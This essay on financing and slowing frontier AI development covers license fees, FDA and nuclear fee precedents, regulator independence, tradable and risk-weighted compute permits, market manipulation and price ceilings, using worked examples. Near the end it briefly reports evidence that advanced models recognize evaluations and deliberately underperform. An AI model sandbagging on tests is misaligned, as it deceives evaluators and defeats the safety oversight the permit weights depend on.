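Federal officials charged nothing for the reviews that held back finished models in mid-2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) dates the executive order behind those reviews to June 1, one day before OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Eleven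 days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the suspension of Anthropic's two models, which returned on July 1.

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". For the government to charge a license fee lawfully, Congress would have to define who needs approval and what they are paying for. Companies could then hold officials to that definition, though the fee itself would not supply the criteria for blocking a release.

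A license fee could save a company money if it paid for enough examiners to prevent a long wait for review. If a model brings in $1 billion a year, keeping it off the market for 19 days, as happened to Anthropic's model, costs about $52 million in revenue.

### Sharing a $100 million regulator

Suppose a regulator costs $100 million a year, the amount in the earlier federal draft. Based on IFP's figures for salaries, overheads, contracts and computing, that would pay for about 220 staff. If five developers split the cost equally, each would owe $20 million a year.

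Twenty million dollars is small compared with what these developers spend. The FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. For a company at that minimum, $20 million is 0.6 percent of yearly spending, and for one that spends $20 billion a year it is 0.1 percent.

The fee is also the same however much a developer trains. At the earlier price of $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP, $20 million would buy about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, but a developer that skips a run of this size still owes the full fee. The fee can fund oversight but hardly slows a developer down, although the license conditions may.

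However, an equal share can be a heavy burden for a small developer. The table divides the same $100 million among five invented companies with combined revenue of $100 billion, first equally and then in proportion to revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Equal share | Equal share as a percentage of revenue | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 million | 0.03 | $60 million |
| $30 billion | $20 million | 0.07 | $30 million |
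| $8 billion | $20 million | 0.25 | $8 million |
| $1.5 billion | $20 million | 1.3 | $1.5 million |
| $0.5 billion | $20 million | 4 | $0.5 million |

If companies split the regulator's costs equally, one just under New York's $500 million revenue threshold would have a good reason to stay there, as some British firms stay below the VAT threshold. Charging in proportion to revenue would reduce the cost of crossing the threshold to about $500,000. New York's law requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't define what they are proportional to, so its new office may have to settle this by regulation.

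Under a fee based on revenue, a company that earns most of its money from advertising could owe many times more than a specialist laboratory that trains just as much. The state could count only revenue from AI, but then an advertising company would have to say how much of its income comes from AI that improves its advertisements. Spending on AI development would be closer to the activity the regulator needs to examine, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of such spending includes security and evaluation, so developers would owe more if they spent more on these precautions.

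### Turning the fee into a brake

Raising the flat fee would be a poor way to slow training, for the same reason that the entry fee in the whole-run tax would be. A fee of $1 billion a year would drive out developers that expected to earn less than that, while the leaders would train about as fast as before.

A fee per licensed run could encourage larger runs, the opposite of what a government worried about scale would want. A $20 million fee adds 14 percent to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP but only 1.4 percent to the cost of a run ten times larger, so developers could save money by combining several modest experiments into one big run.

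A license fee discourages computing only if it rises with the amount of computing a developer uses. Suppose each of the five developers spends $5 billion a year on computing for training, and the government adds a charge of 50 percent. If each doubling of training is worth the same amount to a developer, as in the earlier tax example, each developer cuts its computing by a third, spending $3.3 billion on computing and $1.7 billion on the fee. Together the five pay about $8.3 billion in fees, 83 times what the regulator costs. A charge of 0.4 percent would be enough to fund the regulator, and would reduce computing by about 0.4 percent.

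A single license fee cannot both fund the regulator and slow developers, because a fee high enough to slow them would raise far more than examiners could usefully spend. California's constitution treats most charges above the reasonable cost of a service as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and SB 1047 tied its fees to costs. A legislature that wants to slow development is better off passing a separate tax and keeping the license fee small. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks any application fee large enough to matter would be "outrageous".

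### Drug reviews and their deadlines

The best-studied fee of this kind pays for drug reviews in the United States. In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, manufacturers agreed to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By the late 1990s a decision typically took about a year. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing human drugs.

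Manufacturers owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee does not directly buy approval. The review deadlines seem to have caused more trouble than the payments. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a manufacturer later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

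Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers published a corrected analysis. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterward. They suspected that the deadline cut short the final stage of deliberation, when reviewers address their remaining concerns.

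Faster review also saved lives, because patients got useful drugs sooner. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the fee laws gained patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against a loss of at most about 56,000 from drugs that later proved unsafe. This strongly supports the drug program but applies poorly to AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it until the manufacturer withdraws it. If an AI model's weights leak, no regulator can withdraw them, and a catastrophe could harm people who never used the model.

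An AI agency could collect license fees without promising to decide applications by a set date. If companies insist on a deadline, the law could treat any application still undecided by then as rejected, or let the agency extend the deadline whenever an examiner records an unresolved safety question. Either rule would reduce the pressure to approve at the last minute, though the first would let the agency refuse a model by doing nothing.

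### Nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long recovered most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Applicants pay for reviews by the hour, at $318 in fiscal year 2025, and companies also pay an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor. The total that the commission must recover depends on its budget, so when applicants pay more, the annual fees fall by a similar amount, and taking longer over reviews does little to increase the commission's revenue.

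That arrangement makes each company's bill depend on how many others are paying. As American reactors closed in the 2010s, fewer were left to share the fixed costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor. The problem would be worse with five AI developers. If one dropped out of the $100 million scheme above, each of the other four would owe $25 million instead of $20 million and would have another reason to lobby for a smaller regulator.

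Congress has also decided that full cost recovery discourages newcomers. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. The reduced rate is $148 as of October 2025, and taxpayers cover the difference. An AI law could similarly subsidize a developer's first license application, as the FDA does when it waives the fee for a small company's first drug.

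More worryingly, an executive order of May 2025 told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce this deadline by capping the hourly fees it can recover. If a reviewer then finds a problem late in the process, the commission may be unable to bill for the hours spent on it. An AI regulator with this rule would face the same deadline pressure as the drug agency and would lose money if it resisted.

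### Arguments over the formula

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company with a profit of $60 billion pays at most $30 million. The European Commission raised about €45 million in the first round.

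A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The other companies then cover its share, and Meta complained that these companies were paying a disproportionate amount. An AI fee with a similar cap would miss developers that reinvest all they earn, as a tax on unusual profits would.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because of a procedural error. The Commission had set its method for counting users in those decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error, and the Commission said it would.

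The companies had been disputing a method of counting users, and New York has not published any formula. A legislature can avoid some of these problems by putting the formula in the law, with a worked example, and by basing the fee on a figure that companies already report to investors or tax authorities.

### Keeping the regulator independent

Even with a sound formula, a regulator funded by fees may come to depend on the companies it regulates. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If the authority to collect fees lapsed, the agency would lose the money for a large part of its review staff, so manufacturers can influence it through those negotiations without bribes or threats.

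A fee that rises with compute use creates a different conflict. The 0.4 percent charge, for example, raises $100 million from the five developers. If the government ordered them to cut training by 80 percent, the regulator's income would drop to $20 million just when it had to enforce the order. Its managers would know this when advising the government on whether to give the order. The same conflict would arise if audits relied on income from compute permit sales.

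New York's approach avoids this conflict because the state recovers whatever the work costs by dividing the bill among developers. The proposed California initiative would create another conflict, because penalties would go into the commission's own fund. Penalties could reach 20 percent of a company's California revenue. For a company earning $5 billion there, that would be $1 billion, enough to run the commission for ten years or more. Penalties should go to the state's general fund so that the people who impose them don't benefit from them.

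A guaranteed public budget would reduce the regulator's wider dependence on fees. The FDA may collect its drug fees only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount, adjusted for inflation, so the fees add to public money rather than replace it. An AI regulator could receive, say, $40 million from the treasury and $60 million from developers. It could then keep its most important examiners if the companies tried to block renewal of the fee. Tying the fees to the appropriation would also let the legislature shut off both by withholding the appropriation.

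Staffing rules address officials' hope of a well-paid job in the industry later. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would bar senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after they leave. It would also exclude anyone who had worked at a leading laboratory in the previous three years from these posts. Mowshowitz worries about officials moving back and forth between government and industry but suspects these rules are too harsh. He may be right, because so few people are qualified. The bill would partly offset this problem by letting the agency pay 150 percent of the usual base salary in many positions.

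Some newer proposals have private firms examine developers, which shifts the financial dependence on developers from the regulator to those firms. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire an assessor from a list of government-licensed organizations. It also forbids tying payment for a separate yearly audit to the result, but a developer could still choose an auditor known to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rules against choosing auditors for their leniency and for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

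A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the payment model matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and the regulator could assign an auditor to each company.

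Sending all the fees to the general fund would best protect the regulator's independence, since no company's payment would affect its budget. But the regulator would again have to wait for the legislature to fund it each year, as California's division would have, and fees were attractive because they avoided that. As a compromise, the legislature could appropriate $100 million a year for five years in the law that creates the license, and collect the same amount from developers for the treasury. A bad year for the companies would then not reduce the examiners' budget, and a hostile legislature would have to repeal the law to cut it before the five years were up.

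## Tradable and auctioned compute permits

Tradable permits limit the total amount of computing that developers may use, whereas license fees let them use as much as they can afford. The government decides how many units of computing developers may use in a year, issues that many permits and lets the holders sell them to one another. A developer that trains without enough permits pays a penalty.

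Suppose three laboratories use computing measured in units of 10^26 FLOP. After paying for chips and electricity, Lab A values its next unit at (100 − 10x) million dollars, where x is the number of units it already uses. Lab B values its next unit at (80 − 10x) million dollars, and Lab C at (60 − 10x) million. Without a cap, they would use 10, 8 and 6 units, or 24 in all, because another unit would then be worth nothing to them.

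Now suppose the government issues 12 permits. Each lab wants permits until its next unit is worth no more than the price p, so the market balances when

**(100 − p)/10 + (80 − p)/10 + (60 − p)/10 = 12**

This gives a price of $40 million per unit, at which Labs A, B and C use 6, 4 and 2 units. If the government had given each lab four free permits, Lab C would sell two to Lab A for $80 million. Lab A would gain computing worth $100 million to it, and Lab C would give up computing worth $60 million, so each would be $20 million better off. Together the three labs would get $760 million of value from their 12 units, compared with $720 million without trading.

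A tax of $40 million per unit would have produced the same result, but the government would have needed to know all three curves to set it. The permit price adjusts by itself, unless the government sells extra permits at a ceiling price.

"Value" here means what a lab expects to earn. Trading raised Lab A's computing from four units to six because Lab A expected to earn the most from the extra units, which may have little to do with how carefully it trains.

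### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph's 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a permit system meant to make training cheaper for more careful developers. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are "high-stakes", and would cap the total computing for those runs in each period. Independent evaluators would examine each developer, and their findings would help set a risk weight, which multiplies the number of permits the developer must surrender. Strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would reduce that number, and weak safeguards would increase it.

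Suppose the weights are 1.5 for Lab A, 1 for Lab B and 0.5 for Lab C. At $40 million per permit, a unit of computing now costs Lab A $60 million and Lab C $20 million. Each lab uses four units, and together they surrender 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 permits. The price stays at $40 million only because of the numbers chosen here. If Lab A improved its safeguards enough to reduce its weight to 1, it would use six units and be $100 million a year better off. It would therefore be willing to spend up to that much each year on security and testing, which is the incentive Christoph wants to create.

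He would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties, rather than real-time monitoring of every run, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors catch one undeclared run in five, the penalty has to exceed $200 million per unit to deter a lab from skipping a $40 million permit. Penalties that start low and escalate suit a factory that may cheat every month, but they may not deter a developer that might need to cheat only once.

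Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audit capacity, evaluation facilities and safety research of public value in countries that lack them. Countries could also agree to accept one another's audits, so that developers would not have to repeat them. In the example, an auction raises $480 million a year, nearly five times the $100 million cost of the regulator described earlier. But cutting the total from 12 units to 3 would raise the price to $75 million a unit and reduce revenue to $225 million. Auditors who depended on this money would therefore have the same conflict of interest as a regulator paid from a charge on computing.

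Christoph proposes no figures for the cap or the weights. He names three problems he has not solved: deciding which runs count as high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting runs to stay below the threshold, and keeping monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research.

### A cap on inference that leaves training free

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose using tradable permits to cap the computing that companies use to serve customers, in order to save electricity and help small companies compete. They would leave training uncapped because they fear that a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A government worried about dangerous training could not use their scheme as it stands, but it is the most fully worked-out proposal, and its mathematics also applies to training permits.

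The government would give each large company i a free yearly allowance of

**A_i = O_i × B × C_i**

Here O_i is the company's output, measured in FLOP, and B is a benchmark for how much energy a FLOP should take. C_i is an "assistance factor", normally 1. The government could raise it for a company that runs on hydropower or might otherwise move abroad, and lower it for one that burned fossil fuels or broke the previous year's rules. A company that actually uses energy E_i per FLOP can perform

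**F_i = A_i / E_i**

operations before it needs more allowances.

Suppose a company performs 10^27 FLOP a year for its customers, roughly what Bornstein and Bedi estimate for OpenAI, and the benchmark is 100 gigawatt-hours per 10^26 FLOP. With C = 1, its allowance is 1,000 gigawatt-hours. If its chips need only 80 gigawatt-hours per 10^26 FLOP, it uses 800 and can sell the remaining 200. If they need 125, it uses 1,250 and must buy 250.

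To show that such a market reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi suppose that a model's error falls with computing x as x^(−k), where k is a positive constant, and that each unit of computing costs a. With no permit market, a company picks x to maximize −x^(−k) − ax. The best choice is

**x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))**

Now give the company F units' worth of permits and let it buy or sell at a price b. It earns b(F − x) from selling what it does not use, or pays that much if it is short. It therefore maximizes −x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF. The last term does not depend on x, so the free permits do not affect the choice, and the solution is the same as before with a + b in place of a:

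**x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))**

Since b is positive, x is smaller. If k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, compute use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. A company may gain from the scheme, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use. With these numbers, it gains if its free permits cover more than about 8.3 units.

The algebra is right, but it assumes a fixed positive price b, and a real market might not produce one. Suppose every company is identical and receives permits for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each company wants to sell permits for 2.9 units, and none wants to buy. The price drops to zero, and every company goes back to using 10 units. Permits reduce use when fewer are issued than companies want, and the proof does not show that the formula would issue that few.

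It also takes F as fixed and covers a single year, although O_i depends on past use. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years. In a simple version of that average, one more unit this year raises each of the next two allowances by half a unit. If the company matches the benchmark, it eventually gets back the whole permit it used, so the charge for using more almost disappears.

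This method makes more sense in the steel industry, where output is tons of steel and the permits cover carbon, so a mill can cut emissions without making less steel. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi count FLOP as output. A company that answered the same questions with half the operations would have its allowance cut in half. They praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for this kind of improvement, but their formula would reward it less than buying more efficient chips. Counting answers instead of FLOP would fix this, although companies might then produce more answers than people need.

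### Free permits, auctions and saved permits

A government that caps training could give the permits away or sell them. In a competitive market, this choice does not affect who ends up using them. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. This table shows what each of the three labs pays or receives for its permits. The labs use 6, 4 and 2 units in every row.

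| How the government issues 12 permits | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | pays $240 million | pays $160 million | pays $80 million | receives $480 million |
| Four free permits each | pays $80 million | 0 | receives $80 million | 0 |
| Free permits in proportion to past use (5, 4 and 3) | pays $40 million | 0 | receives $40 million | 0 |

Free permits are easier to get through a legislature because fewer people oppose them. Bornstein and Bedi defend them as a way to prevent "AI leakage", their term for companies moving abroad. Free permits do this only if a company has to stay to receive them. If Lab A could keep its free permits after moving its training overseas, it could sell all of them, giving it another reason to move. Regulators can solve this by tying free permits to current computing use in the country, but that rewards developers for using more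 computing.

Basing permits on past use, which regulators call grandfathering, has a similar problem if developers know about it in advance. Suppose Lab A adds an eleventh unit in the year that will serve as the baseline. It loses $5 million on that unit, but it then receives 5.28 of the 12 permits each year instead of 5, and the extra 0.28 is worth about $11 million a year at the usual price. The law could therefore increase training during the baseline year, even though it is meant to slow training. The legislature could avoid this by choosing a baseline year that is already over, though a new developer would still get nothing and would have to buy permits from companies that want it to fail.

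The government may also issue too many permits. The European Union began its carbon market in 2005 with more permits than companies needed. When the first verified emissions figures came out in 2006, the price fell by about half within weeks, and by 2007 a permit was almost worthless. Christoph notes that regulators then tightened the cap and that covered emissions are now roughly 47 percent lower, though other climate policies and economic changes contributed. An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If labs forecast that they will use 30 units but would actually use only 24, a cap of 24 permits would be 20 percent below the forecast but would not reduce their use.

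Companies could not save the EU's first carbon permits for use after 2007, which is partly why their price collapsed. They could save surplus permits from the recession that followed, and this surplus kept prices low for years. Allowing companies to save permits therefore protects the price but weakens later caps.

Saving permits could also shift AI computing into the more dangerous years. Suppose better algorithms make every unit worth $30 million more to each lab next year. Without saving, the permit price rises from $40 million to $70 million. With saving, and ignoring interest, labs save 4.5 permits this year, and the price is $55 million in both years. They use 7.5 units this year and 16.5 next year, 38 percent above that year's cap, when each unit does more. This shift matters less for carbon, because a ton does about the same damage whichever year it enters the air. An AI regulator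 should probably let permits expire after a year, or accept saved ones only at a steep discount.

The most ambitious auction proposed for AI covers permits to build chips, not to use them for training. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China lead an agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. Member countries let production of computing hardware and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Governments auction permits to build either one, holders can trade them freely, and the public receives the money as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

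Dividing such a cap among countries may be harder than dividing it among companies. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review on the forum LessWrong, expects the robot permits to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. Allocating them by population would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to allocating them by the number of robots each country already has. Compute permits would raise the same dispute, probably with the two countries' positions reversed.

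### Markets with only a few traders

The independence property fails when one trader is big enough to move the price. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1984) models a dominant company trading with many small ones that take the price as given. If the dominant company needs permits, it buys too few, because each extra permit raises the price of all the permits it buys. If it has permits to spare, it sells too few, because each extra sale lowers the price of all the permits it sells. The problem disappears only if its free allocation exactly matches what it would use in a competitive market.

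Suppose each lab has four free permits and Lab A behaves this way, while the others accept the going price. If Lab A buys z permits, the price is 30 + 5z million dollars, and buying one more adds 30 + 10z million to its bill. It buys until this equals the value of its next unit, 60 − 10z million, so it buys 1.5 permits at $37.5 million each instead of 2 at $40 million. Lab A gains $2.5 million by holding back. The three labs together lose about $1.9 million out of $760 million, which is too small to justify a regulator's attention.

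Giving Lab A all 12 permits does more damage. The lab sells 4.5 of them at $47.5 million each when it should sell 6 at $40 million, and the labs together lose $17 million. The difference in damage between a dominant seller and a dominant buyer grows when permits can be saved. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) gives a numerical example from Montero's work with Matti Liski. In it, a company that starts with the whole stock of saved permits raises the initial price by 55 percent and total costs by 28 percent. A dominant buyer that starts with none raises costs by only 7 percent, because sellers expect it to come back for more and hold out for a better price. An AI regulator should therefore worry more about a leading lab with many free permits than about one that has to buy them.

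In Hahn's model, the dominant company is concerned only with the permit price. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added that a company may also buy permits to keep them from competitors. If competitors have to pay more for permits, or cannot get them, they produce less, and the company can charge its own customers more.

AI laboratories would have that motive because they compete for the same customers and a lead in one generation of models may help with the next. Suppose each unit of computing that its rivals go without is worth an extra $30 million to Lab A. Lab A then buys three permits instead of two, leaving five for the other labs. If the extra value is $90 million per unit, Lab A buys six permits at $60 million each. It then uses as much computing as it would without a cap, while Lab B is left with two units and Lab C with none.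 If the extra value were higher still, Lab A would buy additional permits that it would not use.

Montero doubts that the motive would be so easy to see in practice. He extends Hahn's model to a company that dominates both the permit market and its product market. The company can hurt its rivals by selling fewer permits, but it also cuts its own output to raise prices, which leaves it with more permits to sell. In his example the two effects cancel. Prices are too high in both markets, but the company trades exactly as it would in a competitive market, so a regulator would not find the abuse by looking for unusual trades.

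### What happened in other permit markets

For decades, airlines have traded slots, which are rights to take off and land at the busiest US airports. In 1990 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that a 1985 rule allowing airlines to buy and sell slots had "virtually ended new entry" at the four airports it covered. In 1996, GAO's *Barriers to Entry in the Airline Industry* found that established airlines still held nearly all the slots. Low-fare airlines complained that the incumbents would not sell to them. The evidence of deliberate hoarding is weaker, since records from May and June 1990 did not show that airlines with large shares used their slots less than others did. New airlines can be shut out even if every slot is in use, and tradable compute permits could shut out new AI developers in the same way.

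US broadcasting offers a clearer case. In 2016 the government bought back television licenses so that mobile networks could use the frequencies, and stations bid the price at which they would give up theirs. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, show that a company with several stations, like Hahn's seller, had a reason to keep some out of the auction to raise the price of the others. In their simulations, this raised payments to stations by 13.5 to 42.4 percent, though the estimate depends on a model of what each station was worth. The effect is similar in size to that in the three-lab example, where Lab A raised the price by about 19 percent when it held all 12 permits.

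*Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a case in which the aluminum maker Alcoa paid electric utilities not to supply power to its rivals, without buying that power itself. This would raise the rivals' costs and let Alcoa charge more for aluminum. A lab that buys compute permits and leaves them unused would be doing much the same.

Evidence from pollution markets is more reassuring. In the US sulfur market, four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, yet Montero reports that two separate analyses found no sign of market power. The four bought heavily from 2000, but some also sold large numbers of permits, which a buyer trying to hold the price down would not do. Neither analysis compared permit prices with the companies' actual costs, so the question is not quite settled. Many of these companies were regulated utilities with their own territories and had little to gain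 from ruining one another.

In California's market for nitrogen oxide permits, power companies held almost a quarter of the permits, and in 2000 and 2001 they used high permit prices to justify higher bids in the state's electricity market. Montero considers the case very specific to California because it depended on a thin permit market and on companies that expected to have to justify their prices to a regulator. Wisconsin's Fox River program had only one recorded trade, between a paper mill and a municipal wastewater plant, despite large expected savings.

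With three or even six AI developers, the leader might buy up permits to weaken the others, or everyone might refuse to sell to a rival. If the labs in the example each kept their four free permits instead of trading them, they would lose $40 million in value compared with an open market. They would also have equal computing power, so a government that feared one lab getting far ahead might accept that outcome.

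### Auctions, holding limits and expiry

With regular auctions, a new developer would at least not have to ask its competitors for permits, and nobody would start with a large free stock to sell. But bidders can manipulate auctions too. If all buyers pay the same price, a large bidder has a reason to ask for fewer permits than it wants, just as Lab A bought 1.5 instead of 2. Three labs could also agree to bid for four permits each, which would remove competition and bring the price close to zero.

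Montero has designed a rebate to correct the underbidding. With it, each company pays only the value that the others lose because it took its permits. In the three-lab example, Lab A would pay $150 million for its six permits instead of $240 million, Lab B $120 million instead of $160 million, and Lab C $70 million instead of $80 million. Because a company's own bid no longer affects what it pays for a given number of permits, it does best by bidding honestly. Montero tested the rebate on data from five polluters along Chile's Bio-Bio River. Their total costs came to $6.2 million a year under the auction, compared with $11.7 million if each had to meet the same limit. The rebate does not help against a lab that bids high to keep permits from its rivals, since that lab wants more permits than it can profitably use.

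A holding limit deals with that more directly. If no company may own more than half of the 12 permits, Lab A can still buy the six it would use in a competitive market, but not the ten it would buy to crush Lab C. Limits from larger markets would be too strict. For example, the carbon auctions of the northeastern US states let one bidder buy at most a quarter of the permits on offer, but under that limit three labs could use only nine of the 12. The limit would also have to cover subsidiaries and investors acting for a lab, or Lab A could hoard permits through them.

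Expiry makes hoarding more expensive, because a lab that leaves permits idle has to buy new ones the next year. But expiry cannot undo the damage to a competitor that has already lost a year of training. For airports, the American Antitrust Institute (2015) supported a stricter rule under which airlines lose slots they do not use. It also supported a resale market and safeguards on incumbents' purchases. Such a rule depends on good records of slot use. GAO's *Slot-Controlled Airports* recommended that the aviation regulator require airlines to report it in a standard format, and the regulator did so.

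Use-it-or-lose-it rules can encourage waste, since an airline can keep its slots by flying nearly empty planes. Airlines can also use extra flights to exclude competitors, and The Sling's *Dehubbing Competitors at the Airport* accuses United Airlines of scheduling too many flights at Chicago's O'Hare for this reason. A lab at risk of losing its permits could run pointless training or, worse, useful training that it would otherwise have skipped. The regulator would do better to take back unused permits a few months before they expire, auction them again, and give the proceeds to the lab that held them.

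Antitrust law adds a complication. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

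The labs would run a serious legal risk if they set up a permit market among themselves, because an agreement to limit how much each of them produces is close to what the subscribers allege. A cap that Congress imposed would be much safer for them. Even then, two labs negotiating over permits would learn about each other's training plans, since an offer to buy five permits would reveal that a large run was coming. The law should require all trades to go through an exchange that the regulator runs, where labs submit sealed bids and see only the price.

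### Equal FLOP, unequal harm

A carbon market can treat all tons alike because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, finds permits less attractive for AI because a FLOP that a leading lab uses for research is not interchangeable with one that a startup uses. Christoph himself writes that "Compute is not harm". When Lab C sells two permits to Lab A, the total stays at 12, but the danger could rise if Lab A is close to a new and risky capability, or fall if Lab A is the more careful of the two.

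*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises governments not to base high-stakes decisions on compute alone. Training compute has since become a worse measure if regulators count only pre-training. Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, now matters more, as does the compute a model uses while answering. They want any legal threshold to be easy to change. Changing a threshold is harder with permits than with a reporting rule, because redefining compute would change the value of permits companies had already bought.

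Risk weights answer part of the objection. If evaluators could show that a unit of Lab A's computing was three times as dangerous as a unit of Lab C's, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would require Lab A to hold three times as many permits per unit. But evaluators would need to measure danger finely enough to tell a 1.5 from a 1. A single weight for a whole company would also hide differences between its runs, since a lab might train a harmless weather model one month and a system that writes cyberattacks the next. Each high-stakes run should have its own weight.

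Labs would also put heavy pressure on the evaluators to lower their weights. A reduction from 1.5 to 1 is worth $100 million a year to Lab A, whether it improves its safeguards or merely persuades the evaluators that it has. If the evaluators are too lenient with every lab, the cap no longer limits computing. At a weight of 0.5, twelve permits cover 24 units, which is all the computing the three labs would have used without a cap.

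Banks have long faced the same temptation. The international Basel rules require them to hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans and other assets, and many banks may use their own models to calculate that risk. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), banks chose favorable assumptions, and regulators responded with a floor. A bank's own calculation can no longer reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result.

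Mehta proposes similar protections for AI, though for safety requirements on models that labs use internally, not for permits. He would score a model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Any trained evaluator could assign the factors using a published table. Labs would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check them, with penalties for serious misstatements. If the standard table gave Lab A a weight of 1.5, a floor like the banks' would prevent it from claiming a weight below about 1.09.

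These protections depend on accurate tests, and Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform. He also concedes that auditors have no equivalent of a balance sheet for checking a lab's capabilities. Officials could also abuse the weights by quietly raising one to punish a lab that had fallen out of political favor. He recommends a right to appeal to the courts and an oversight board that includes labs and civil society groups.

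The regulator could also keep the average weight at 1, so that lowering one lab's weight would raise the others'. Competitors would then have a reason to challenge a lenient evaluation of that lab, and lenient evaluations could not make 12 permits cover 24 units of computing.

Even an accurate weight only raises the price of computing. Suppose evaluators decide that Lab A is very dangerous and give it a weight of 2.5, while the other labs keep theirs at 1 and 0.5. The permit price settles at $32 million, and Lab A still trains with two units, or 2×10^26 FLOP. Lab A would drop out at $40 million a permit, when its first unit would cost as much as it is worth, but the price falls if it stops buying. To prevent Lab A from training at all, the government has to refuse it a license.

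## A cap with a price ceiling

A regulator can stop a dangerous lab by refusing it a license, but licensed labs may still find permits far more expensive than the government expected. A price ceiling, often called a safety valve, limits what they pay for each permit. The regulator still issues a fixed number of permits, but promises to sell more at a set price to anyone who wants them.

In the three-lab market, where 12 permits trade at $40 million each, a ceiling of $50 million changes nothing at first. A lab that wants another permit can buy it from a rival for $10 million less than the regulator charges, so the labs still use 12 units.

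Suppose a breakthrough then makes every unit worth $30 million more to each lab. Without a ceiling, the permit price would rise to $70 million. With one, no lab pays a rival more than $50 million, and each buys from the regulator until its next unit is worth only that much:

**(130 − 50)/10 + (110 − 50)/10 + (90 − 50)/10 = 18**

Labs A, B and C now use 8, 6 and 4 units. The regulator has sold six extra permits for a total of $300 million, and the labs' total use is 50 percent above the cap. Once the price reaches the ceiling, the cap works like a tax of $50 million per unit.

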